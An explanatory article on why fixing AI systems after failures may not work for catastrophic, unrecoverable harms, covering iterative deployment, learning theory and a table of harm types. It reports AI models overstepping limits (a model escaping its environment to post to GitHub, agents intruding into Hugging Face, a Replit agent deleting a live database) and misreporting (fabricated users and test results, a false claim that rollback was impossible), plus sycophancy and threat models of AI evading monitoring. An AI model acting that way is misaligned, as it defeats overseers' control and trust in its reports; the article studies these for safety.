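# Catastrophic harms that allow no second attempt, and the limits of fixing AI systems after they fail

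## How AI systems are fixed after they fail, and the argument that some harms rule this out

Fix-after-failure is a safety strategy in which the maker of a system corrects it after it fails. Most engineering relies on this to some degree. Carmakers recall models with faulty brake lines, and software companies ship updates after break-ins. Companies that build large AI models depend on it heavily because they train a model on large amounts of data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and they learn much of what it will do in a new situation only by putting it there. Critics, including some former employees of the leading companies, argue that the strategy cannot work for the worst harms AI might cause, such as a biological attack that starts a pandemic or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. After the first such event, there might be nobody left to make the correction,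 or the harm might be too great for any correction to make up for.

### The loop of release and repair

The strategy is a loop. A developer releases a system to a group of users, which may be the whole public or a few dozen employees. Someone detects a failure, and the developer looks for its cause. The developer then makes a patch, checks that it works, and releases the system again. A patch here means any change to the system or its safeguards in response to the failure.

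OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one full pass through this loop. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had built a model to work alone for very long periods on hard problems, and gave it to a limited group of staff under monitoring. The model did things that no pre-release test had caught. In one experiment, its users told it to post results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. Entrants in the public contest it was working on were asked to submit on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model got out of its restricted environment and submitted the results there.

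OpenAI paused access, and its staff turned the failures they had seen into new tests. They also found that the model lost track of instructions during long sessions, so they trained it to retain them. They added a monitor that follows an entire session and can halt it, and they gave users a better view of what the model was doing. To check these changes, they replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. This check was rough, because a replayed session does not always go the way it did the first time. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity and resumed limited access. Several weeks later, the company had seen no serious circumvention.

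Even in this mild case, OpenAI could not undo the leak. It closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leaked technique was for training small language models faster, so the harm was slight.

Patches differ in what they change. Retraining changes the model. A filter blocks certain requests, answers or actions without changing the model. User restrictions limit who may use the system or what they may use it for. A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one, and a shutdown withdraws the system temporarily or permanently. Rollbacks and shutdowns work only while the developer controls the running copies. A company can no longer recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model.

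Researchers have begun to automate the process of fixing AI systems after they fail. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, built an incident-response system for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software tools. After each step the agent takes, AIR checks a set of rules written in plain language. Each rule names the tool whose use triggers it, the condition that counts as an incident, and the remedy. One rule covers an agent that has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. The agent must delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed. It then abandons the task and writes a guardrail, which is another rule that checks its future plans and blocks any that seem likely to cause the same incident.

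Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on an agent that wrote and ran code, one that handled household objects and one that used a web browser, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. Rates of detection, remedy and prevention of recurrence were all above 90%. AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, though it made such tasks take about 40% longer. The browser agent failed most of its 35 safe tasks for reasons unrelated to AIR.

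In 18 of the 25 risk categories tested for the coding agent, the researchers recorded no remedy because there was nothing to restore. The agent had already deleted the file or posted it online, so success meant blocking the next attempt. When the researchers asked a language model to write the rules instead, it sometimes prescribed restoring a deleted file, which the agent could not do. The hand-written rules came from the test sets' descriptions of the hazards, so the headline rates apply to kinds of failure that somebody had already described. A qualitatively different kind usually needed a new rule.

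### The case for learning from release

OpenAI calls its version of the strategy iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and improving their safeguards as problems appear. The fullest defence of it is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which the company published in or shortly before March 2025. The defence depends on a view of how AI progresses. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, to arrive as a sudden jump from solving toy problems to solving world-changing ones. On that view, developers can only rehearse for the jump, and should treat present systems with more caution than their power warrants. OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model.

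OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the one before. If that is right, the current system is the best available source of lessons about the next. Releasing it exposes kinds of misuse that researchers had not thought of, gives society time to adapt while the stakes are still fairly low, and lets people benefit from it. The company does not believe that theory alone can predict every problem of alignment, the task of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, so it wants to observe systems in real use as well as in the laboratory.

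The post acknowledges harms as severe as an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", and it describes lessons from earlier models as useful for later ones but not definitive. OpenAI also foresees models whose risks are unacceptable even when weighed against their benefits. It would test such models in secure settings, and might then limit them to trusted users or constrained environments, or release only tools and technologies that the models had developed. So iterative deployment, as OpenAI describes it, does not commit the company to releasing every model and seeing what happens.

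Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post tilts the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If a harm has no warning signs, a developer applying that standard might not have such evidence until the harm has occurred.

### Robinson's objection and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson made a broader objection when he resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. In his three and a half years there, he had helped draft the preparedness framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. The Express Tribune reported this record in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), along with his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", which The Atlantic had published on October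 3.

Robinson granted that trial and error had served OpenAI well. But he argued that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable, according to the extracts in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). His examples included the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) paraphrases the same argument.

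A method that improves AI systems by studying their failures needs failures to study. The same is true for harmless products, but it becomes a problem when the harm from a failure grows with the system's capability. Each round of failure and repair then tends to involve more harm than the last, and eventually a failure may do more harm than anyone should accept, even if every earlier repair succeeded.

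Robinson wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. OpenAI's 2025 post also names aerospace and nuclear power among the models for its layered defences, so the two sides disagree only about whether the company has followed these models. Robinson blamed much of the problem on pace, because he and his colleagues were too busy with the next launch to consider large changes. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the company.

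In reply, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was also tightening security in its research and testing environments and expanding its work with outside testers. In the fuller statement that Bot Mutiny published, Pusateri added that better real-time monitoring would let the company catch worrying behaviour earlier in training.

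Failures will still occur, but the reply is that OpenAI can arrange for them to happen earlier and in more enclosed settings, where they do less harm. The company had drawn much the same lesson that July from its long-running model. OpenAI argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers have to discover the rest through limited and closely watched use. It also accepted that missed failures may have greater consequences as models take on longer tasks. Robinson and his former employer therefore share more premises than the tone of the exchange suggests. They disagree about whether a developer can keep the failures small enough to learn from.

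### What the loop needs in order to work

People can fix an AI system after it fails only if the failure is visible, they can find its cause, they have time to act, and someone is still in a position to act. The episode with OpenAI's long-running model met all four conditions. Monitoring detected the misbehaviour, and in at least one case staff could read the model's purpose in its written reasoning. The damage built up slowly enough for people to intervene, and the model ran where OpenAI could stop it.

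Fixing an AI system can make its remaining faults harder to see. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters can mark down only the faults they notice, so training on their ratings removes those faults and tends to favour any that raters regularly overlook. The model's record improves while part of the problem remains. A hospital that rewards its wards for reporting fewer accidents runs a similar risk. Researchers with a more favourable view of RLHF respond that it repairs some faults and conceals others, and that how much it does of each is an open question.

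Finding the cause is hard when nobody knows what to look for. A test checks only for problems that someone thought of, and a design can do exactly what its users wanted while also having a dangerous second use that nobody considered. Developers could ask another AI system what they have missed, which helps if they can check the answer. People without the relevant expertise may be unable to tell a correct warning from a confident mistake, and they have the same difficulty when choosing human experts.

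Developers can run out of time to fix a technology because its harms appear too slowly or because its capabilities grow too fast. Leaded petrol made engines run better, and short laboratory tests could not reveal what decades of exhaust would do to the people who breathed it. With AI, many worry that capability will jump so fast that developers get no round of testing and fixing between a harmless system and a dangerous one. Gradual progress helps but does not remove the difficulty. If there is a deadline, the number of rounds before it is finite, and because each generation of models behaves somewhat differently, developers do not spend all those rounds on the same problem.

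The fourth condition fails if a system resists correction or shutdown, or if the harm kills or disempowers the people who would have made the repair. It could also fail less dramatically, if people follow a system's misleading advice and so give up their means of correcting the system later.

Some alignment researchers argue that safety research should concentrate on failures that the ordinary loop of noticing and fixing faults handles badly. They expect companies to fix the faults customers notice even without help from safety research, because those faults lose them business. The failures that could still cause a catastrophe would then mostly be ones the loop handles badly. Other researchers think the loop works to varying degrees rather than simply working or failing, and that research can sometimes make a hidden problem visible enough to work on by trial and error.

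### The argument in four steps

The critics' argument concerns single-shot harms, which people must prevent the first time. Some of these are final, meaning that nobody able to correct the cause remains afterwards. Others are unacceptable, meaning that people could still correct the cause, but the first occurrence does more damage than society would accept. All other harms are recoverable, meaning that people can correct the cause and repair the damage at an acceptable cost.

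1. Fix-after-failure learns only from failures that have occurred.
2. Some AI harms are final or unaffordable the first time.
3. Milder failures do not teach enough to prevent the first severe one or to bound its chance.
4. So safety against these harms must be established before they occur.

Step 1 nearly follows from the definition of the strategy. It covers failures in tests and limited internal use as well as public ones, because OpenAI's staff learned from their long-running model the same way they would have from a public product.

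Step 2 is an empirical claim, and the critics need only one real example for their argument to apply. They usually offer two: a pandemic that began with an AI-assisted attack, and a lasting loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop one or more AI systems. After such a pandemic, people could probably still correct the system that helped, so it belongs, if anywhere, among the harms too severe to accept even once. Loss of control is the standard candidate for a harm that leaves people unable to correct the system afterward.

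A defender of iterative deployment could accept both of those steps and still reject the conclusion, so the argument needs step 3. The defender could point to precursors, which are milder failures that share part of their cause or course with a severe one. Failed attempts at misuse might teach developers how to stop an attack that would otherwise succeed, and small escapes from test environments might teach them how to prevent a large one. OpenAI's picture of continuous progress, in which developers learn from each system how to handle the next, is a reply of this kind. According to step 3, fixing precursors does not reliably prevent the severe failure, and a record of small failures, however long, does not give a reliable upper bound on tail risk, the chance of outcomes far worse than those usually observed.

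If developers can't learn enough from the severe harm or from milder harms of the same kind, they need other grounds for calling a system safe before it is in a position to do the harm. One proposed form is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Step 4 is narrower than Robinson's declaration that "the time for trial and error is over", because it still lets developers repair recoverable harms after they happen.

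## What makes a harm unrecoverable, and why learning from errors then breaks down

The critics' argument depends on some AI harms being final or too damaging to accept even once. Critics often call such harms "irreversible", but that word is too broad. Every death is irreversible, yet carmakers and airlines have made their products much safer by studying fatal accidents. To identify the harms for which fixing systems after they fail doesn't work, we need to separate four properties: severity, irreversibility, finality, and being too damaging to accept even once.

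### Four properties of a harm

A harm is severe if it does a lot of damage, and irreversible if nobody can restore what it destroyed. Either property can occur without the other. A flood could wreck every building in an evacuated town, but the residents could rebuild them all. A burnt family photograph can't be restored, but its loss matters to very few people.

A harm is final when no one is left who can correct its cause. A fatal car crash is irreversible but not final, because there are still engineers who can redesign the brakes.

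Whether a harm would prevent any second attempt is a question of fact, but whether it is too severe to accept even once is a value judgement. Two people could agree that engineers could fix a system after an accident that killed ten thousand people, and still disagree about whether society should risk learning that way.

A harm is recoverable if it is neither final nor too severe to bear, even if some of the people it affects do not recover. A country, for example, recovers from an air crash in which passengers die.

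### Recoverable for whom?

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which can be endurable or terminal. A terminal harm destroys its targets or cripples them so badly that they can never live the sort of life they aspire to. A stolen car is a personal, endurable harm, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Bostrom calls a risk existential if it is both global and terminal, so that it could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

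Whether a harm is endurable or terminal depends on who suffers it. Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable for humanity, though it could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups. He adds that an endurable harm is not necessarily acceptable. Most people would consider such a war unacceptable, even though humanity could recover from it.

Only the people and organizations that survive a failure can learn from it. After a patient dies of a wrong dose, the hospital can correct its procedures. When a company goes bankrupt after an accident, its competitors can still read the investigators' findings.

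States can also fail in ways that leave them no second attempt. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay on superintelligent AI, cites the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building along its borders in 1929. French commanders left the Ardennes forest less protected because they expected a German army to need at least three days to cross it, and probably a week, which would give them time to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans got through too fast for that, and France fell before it could apply the lesson, though its allies still could.

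Humanity as a whole has no such outsiders. Bostrom therefore concludes that people cannot manage existential risks by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience. He also doubts that existing institutions and attitudes would work much better, because people developed them by living through disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and repeated influenza epidemics, none of which threatened the whole species.

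A harm can be unrecoverable without killing anyone. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes existential catastrophe as a loss of humanity's potential, which can happen through extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia". In such a dystopia, billions of people might be alive and know exactly what had gone wrong, but the harm would be permanent because none of them had the power to correct it.

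People living through such an event could not be certain that it was final. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines that AI helps a totalitarian regime take control of the world, apparently for good. An observer soon afterwards would naturally call this an existential catastrophe. But if the regime fell before long, the takeover would not have destroyed most of the value of humanity's future, so under a definition based on actual results it would never have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves considers defining the term by expected loss instead, which is closer to what people can judge at the time.

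Calling a harm final is also a forecast, and it could be wrong. This uncertainty is a limited obstacle to planning, because a harm can be unacceptable even if people later recover from it. If people regained control after thirty years of worldwide dictatorship, they could correct whatever had caused it, but few would say the lesson was worth the harm.

### The update that ended all updates

The Viking 1 lander is a good test of these definitions because its failure was final but not severe. NASA sent it to Mars in the 1970s, and it worked there for six years before its battery began to degrade seriously. Its designers had expected something to go wrong where no technician could reach it, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. *Irretrievability* recounts that engineers sent an update on November 11, 1982 to make the battery discharge to a set minimum voltage instead of for a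 fixed time after each charge.

The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. With the antenna no longer aimed at the orbiter, the lander could not receive another update. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing but never regained contact.

Nobody was hurt, and the people who understood the lander were alive and eager to repair it. The harm was still final for the mission, because the engineers had lost the only channel they could use to make repairs. NASA could recover from the loss by protecting that channel better on later probes.

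*Irretrievability* concludes from this that a radio link for updates does not make a probe accessible, because if the link fails, engineers cannot reach the machine to repair it. This is right, but some links are much harder to break than others. Viking 1 would have survived the same mistake if it had kept its antenna instructions in memory that no update could overwrite. Engineers who rely on fixing a system later can therefore tolerate many faults elsewhere in it, but very few in the parts they use to fix it. For an AI system, those parts include the monitoring, the means of retraining and the ability to shut it down.

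### What it is worth to know that mistakes are few

One of the simplest mathematical results in computer science about learning from errors makes it look very powerful. Imagine a forager who judges mushrooms one at a time as safe or poisonous and has a list of N candidate rules for telling them apart. One rule is always right, and the forager finds out about every mistake.

Under the halving algorithm, the forager follows the majority of the rules still on the list. When the majority is wrong, the forager crosses off every rule in that majority, which is at least half the list. After m mistakes, at most N/2ᵐ rules remain. The right rule is never wrong, so it always remains. N/2ᵐ must therefore be at least 1, so m is at most log₂ N.

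With 2²⁰ (1,048,576) rules on the list, the forager makes at most 20 mistakes, however many mushrooms there are. Doubling the list adds only one more possible mistake. If fixing AI systems after they fail worked like this, even a developer who knew very little at the start would soon have a reliable system.

But the bound limits only the number of mistakes, not how much harm each one does. The forager could make a mistake on the first mushroom, and if that mushroom is deadly, a limit of 19 more mistakes does not help. A better way of counting votes would not help either, because as long as two rules on the list disagree about a mushroom and nothing favours one over the other, the forager might follow the wrong one.

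The forager can avoid mistakes altogether if it can ask an expert who already knows the answers. It acts only when all the remaining rules agree, and asks otherwise. Each question eliminates at least one wrong rule, so the forager asks at most N − 1 questions. With the same list, the worst case changes from 20 mistakes to 1,048,575 questions.

### How small chances of ruin add up

Most theories of learning use average performance as the measure of success. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that this standard allows a learner to make any number of mistakes, however serious, as long as the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. When one mistake can end everything, the average is the wrong measure, because the learner has to survive every round. Its chance of doing so is the product of its chances of surviving each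 one.

Suppose each new generation of AI models carries a 1% chance of an unrecoverable harm. The chance of at least one such harm is nearly 40% over 50 generations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 63% over 100. To keep the total risk over 50 generations down to 1%, developers would have to hold the risk of each generation to about one in 5,000.

Each 1% in the calculation must be the chance of ruin given that everyone has survived so far, but the risks need not be independent. That chance can fall over the generations. If the 1% reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether a training method is safe at all, the first generation might settle it, and the total would stay at 1%. The total also stays low if developers learn quickly enough. If they halve the risk with every generation, starting from 1%, the total never reaches 2%.

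The 40% figure is based on the assumption that developers keep taking the same risk and never get better at avoiding it. A defender of iterative deployment would say that getting better is the whole purpose of the strategy. But developers would have to learn how to make an unrecoverable harm less likely without ever having seen one, so they would have to learn from something else.

### Low stakes and high stakes

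*Low-stakes alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes when repeated correction would be enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Developers then don't have to foresee every difficult case. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but developers can retrain it on the new cases before it does much harm. This requires that no AI system in the world can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

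Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest loss any one decision can cause, assuming the system behaves well from then on. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before training can take account of a new case. Over T decisions, the aim is to lose no more than some constant times ρk√T compared with a perfectly aligned system, so that the average loss per decision shrinks even if the total keeps growing. The reasoning is that the total loss is the sum of the losses from each decision, and mathematicians have proved limits on such sums for some simple kinds of learning problem. Those proofs don't cover neural networks, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them in practice.

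Over a million decisions, with k and the constant both equal to 1, the system may lose up to 1,000 times the loss from its worst possible decision, because the square root of a million is 1,000. That is a strong guarantee if the worst decision is to send a rude email, but it would still allow the system to end civilisation if that were the worst decision.

Developers can therefore lower the stakes by limiting what any one decision can do, or by responding faster. The monitor that OpenAI added to its long-running model can halt a session, which limits the damage the model can do before someone responds.

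Christiano calls the rest of the alignment problem "handling catastrophes" and says he does not quite know how to state it precisely. He also warns that low stakes do not guarantee safety. Even if every large change to government or infrastructure had to happen in thousands of small steps, AI systems could make things steadily worse if people did not understand the steps, because people retrain a system only when they can tell it has done something bad. Society might then lose control without any single decision having been irreversible.

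### Exploring a world with traps

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that has to explore, trying out actions to learn which ones bring reward. Much of the theory about such agents assumes that they can get from any situation to any other, which would make every mistake recoverable. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) looked at what happens without that assumption.

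An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This is a weak standard. An agent that falls into a trap where all rewards are zero forever meets it from then on, because no other agent could do better there.

Cohen and colleagues proved that an asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, as long as no course of action in its environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. For an advanced agent in the real world, that would usually involve losing many other abilities too.

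The proof shows that such an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has tried something 100 times without benefit and gives up. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which the 101st attempt brings maximal reward forever. An agent that must do well in every computable environment cannot ignore this one, so it has to try again. The same reasoning applies to actions that might destroy it. If each such attempt has at least a fixed chance ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows.

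One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out safely. It was sensible to leave the question unanswered, and an agent can do the same if its designers don't require asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent that weighs the value of exploring against its risks may reasonably stop exploring. The theorem therefore rules out one ambitious goal for learning agents, but leaves open whether a more cautious agent could learn enough to be useful.

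### Learning by asking for help

One way to learn about a danger without trying it is to ask someone who already knows. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, called Mentee, that explores by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control.

Plaut and colleagues studied how much help such an agent needs. In each round, their agent faces a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of causing a catastrophe, and the agent is never shown that chance. The agent aims to avoid catastrophe over all the rounds nearly as well as the mentor would, while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

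They first show that this is impossible in general. To prove it, they divide the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in any other. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most sections, and it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but the agent makes a great many of them.

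Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and each wrong guess carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. If the agent asks for help in hardly any sections, it will make about 500,000 wrong guesses and have about a four in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe. A mentor who knew the safe action in every section would certainly avoid it.

Their second result is more encouraging. It applies when the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods, and when an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent follows a standard learning method but asks for help whenever a situation is unlike those it has already asked about. The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake from being very dangerous. As the rounds continue, both the extra chance of catastrophe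 and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help fall towards zero.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) later extended this to agents that must also earn high rewards, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They begin with an agent that must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If the agent has no information about which is which, no learning method can guarantee a good result. The theories they survey avoid this problem by assuming that all errors are recoverable, by giving the agent knowledge in advance, or by letting it ask for help. They prove that an agent with a mentor can eventually do nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

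The agent can still need a lot of help. The number of questions it asks grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of features that describe a situation. With ten features and a million rounds, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 530,000 questions, so the agent asks in more than half the rounds. The method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which nobody knows how to build for realistic systems. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

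This approach also requires a mentor who is almost always safe. A human surgeon can supervise a surgical robot because surgeons already know how to operate safely. Plaut and colleagues suggest that where no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. Where AI could cause the worst harms, it is hard to say who the mentor would be, since nobody has experience supervising a system much more capable than they are.

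### Limiting what the system can do

Developers could also let a system act without help but limit how capable it is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent whose designer gives it a fixed objective that scores outcomes, regardless of how the agent achieves them. The designer cannot write down everything people value, so the objective is only an approximation.

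Marklund and colleagues compare two ways an agent can go wrong. An agent that knows nothing about the world is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. An agent that understands the world very well but pursues an objective unrelated to what people want may rearrange the world to suit that objective, which is far worse. They call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two outcomes.

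In their main theorem, Marklund and colleagues prove that a safe objective for a highly capable agent must contain a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants. This minimum rises as good outcomes become rarer. It also rises when any particular outcome is less likely to be achievable, because the objective must then identify many good outcomes as alternatives. They suggest that for an agent that writes software for an energy grid, describing a single outcome might take terabytes of data, and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

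The conclusion depends heavily on these estimates. Suppose the best possible outcome is worth 1, the threshold for catastrophe is 0.5, and pursuing an unrelated objective gives a result of about 0.001. If even the most achievable outcome is within reach only one time in a million, the minimum is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which any designer could supply. The requirement becomes impossible to meet only if good outcomes are far rarer or far harder to achieve than assumed here.

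The grid example shows why patches alone may not solve the problem. If the objective counts power cuts, the agent might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns. If the objective also requires the software to pass tests in a simulator, the agent might alter the simulator. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can patch any particular failure once they have identified it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

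They also proved that limiting capability can help, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from the harmless behaviour of an uninformed agent and limit how far the agent may depart from it in pursuit of its objective. Even if the designer can supply only a little information, some combination of objective and limit lets the agent do better than the harmless starting point, provided that some of the starting behaviours that look equally good are in fact better than others.

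The theorem does not show how to find the right degree of freedom, and the improvement it guarantees could be tiny. A developer who searched for the limit by increasing the agent's freedom until something went wrong would be relying on trial and error again.

These results apply to objectives that the designer fixes before the agent starts learning about the world. Marklund and colleagues say designers should do better by updating the objective as they watch the agent act. Designers would then be relying again on noticing and correcting failures, which works only while they survive the failures and can still change the objective.

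### Does the real world resemble the worst case?

Most of these theorems assume a world that gives the learner as little help as possible. Cohen and colleagues' agent must take every computable environment seriously, including bizarre ones in which the 101st attempt leads to paradise. People do not reason this way. A child who knows some physics doesn't need to jump off a roof to find out whether he can fly. Their theorem also applies over unlimited time and does not give the chance of disaster within any fixed number of model generations.

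Plaut and colleagues' impossibility result depends on safety in one situation giving no information about safety in another. If they instead assume that similar situations have similar safe actions, and that the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the problem becomes solvable in principle. The main theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes a related assumption, that the agent can't use what it learns about the value of one outcome to judge any other. In a second theorem, the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. This can reduce the information needed for a safe objective, though Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount would probably still be prohibitive.

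The real world might also provide warnings that these models leave out. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after serious but nonfatal food poisoning. Their model does not include this kind of learning, which they leave to future work, but it is the kind that defenders of iterative deployment rely on most. The theorems therefore do not prove the third step of the critics' argument, that milder failures teach too little to prevent severe ones. They show that a learner needs a substitute for experiencing the catastrophe itself, such as warnings, sound theory or expert help.

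The worst case is more realistic with an intelligent opponent than with accidents. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon will look for requests that a developer's safeguards do not cover, and a misaligned AI system trying to avoid correction could look for gaps in its developer's monitoring. The developer can then rely less on new cases resembling past ones, because the opponent can deliberately choose a case the developer has never seen.

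## Which AI harms can be corrected after they happen

Fixing a faulty AI system does not always undo the damage it caused. It helps to ask of each harm whether fixing the system stops the damage, whether people can restore what was lost, and whether anyone can withdraw the cause so that it does no more harm elsewhere. All three are possible when a map app sends drivers down a closed road. If a chatbot leaks a patient's medical records, the developer can close the leak, but nobody can make the people who read the records forget what they learned.

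The answers vary widely across the harms that AI systems have caused or might cause:

| Kind of harm | Does fixing the system stop the damage? | Can people restore the loss? | Can anyone withdraw the cause? | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour by a model the developer hosts | Mostly | Mostly, except where users have acted on its advice | Yes, by a rollback | Recoverable, because the developer controls every copy |
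| Accidental deletion of data | Yes | Yes, if a separate copy survives | Yes, by limiting the agent's access | Recoverable, because people can copy data in advance |
| Self-harm after chatbot conversations | Only for later users | No | Partly, by retraining and user restrictions | Permanent for the victim, but recoverable for the population |
| Sexual deepfakes | No, because copies keep circulating | No | Partly, because other tools can make them | Permanent for the victim, and only partly correctable for the population |
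| Cyberattack on one organisation | Usually | Data yes, stolen secrets no | Usually, by closing the security hole | Usually recoverable, because outside help is available |
| Cyberattack on many organisations at once | No, because each needs its own repair | Slowly | Usually, but not everywhere at once | Depends on scale, because repair teams run short |
| Release of dangerous model weights or methods | No | Depends on how people use them | No | Not final, because people can still build defences, but unaffordable if those come too late |
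| Gradual loss of human influence | There is no single system to fix | Only while people have the power to do it | There is no single cause | Recoverable early on, but final if people lose the means of reversing it |

### Failures that a rollback undid

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. Staff monitored early use for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction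 was complete about two days after OpenAI recognised the problem, and users had the faulty version for four or five days.

OpenAI could act this fast because it ran every copy of the model and still had the old version. But it had missed the problem before release, when automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway. One likely cause was that the company had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy and treat it as a reason to block a launch. The rollback could not undo anything users had already done with the model's encouragement, such as quitting a job in anger.

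In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing in the live system should change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It had also made up 4,000 users and produced false test results, according to *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025).

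When Lemkin looked into restoring the data, the agent wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin posted on July 18 that the rollback had worked, in messages that LatestLY reproduced. Replit began work that weekend on separating test databases from live ones. It also improved its rollback system and started building a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

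The data was recoverable throughout, but Lemkin could easily have given up on it. He told Fortune that next time he would challenge what the agent told him. People who depend on undoing an AI system's mistakes therefore need a way to find out, independently of the system, what they can undo. Navneet and Chandra put much of the blame on how people had deployed the agent, an experimental tool that had direct access to live data and could run destructive commands without anyone's approval.

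### Permanent for the victim, correctable for others

If someone harms themselves after talking to a chatbot, a later patch cannot undo the harm. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility, but it introduced parental controls that September, more than five months after his death. It had corrected the sycophantic update within a few days.

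These harms differ partly in how the developer finds out about them. The sycophantic tone appeared in a huge number of conversations at once, and users shared examples in public. A dangerous conversation with one distressed person is private, and the developer may hear of it only when relatives find the transcript. The company can then make later conversations safer, so society can recover from the harm as it does from fatal car crashes, though this does not make the first deaths acceptable.

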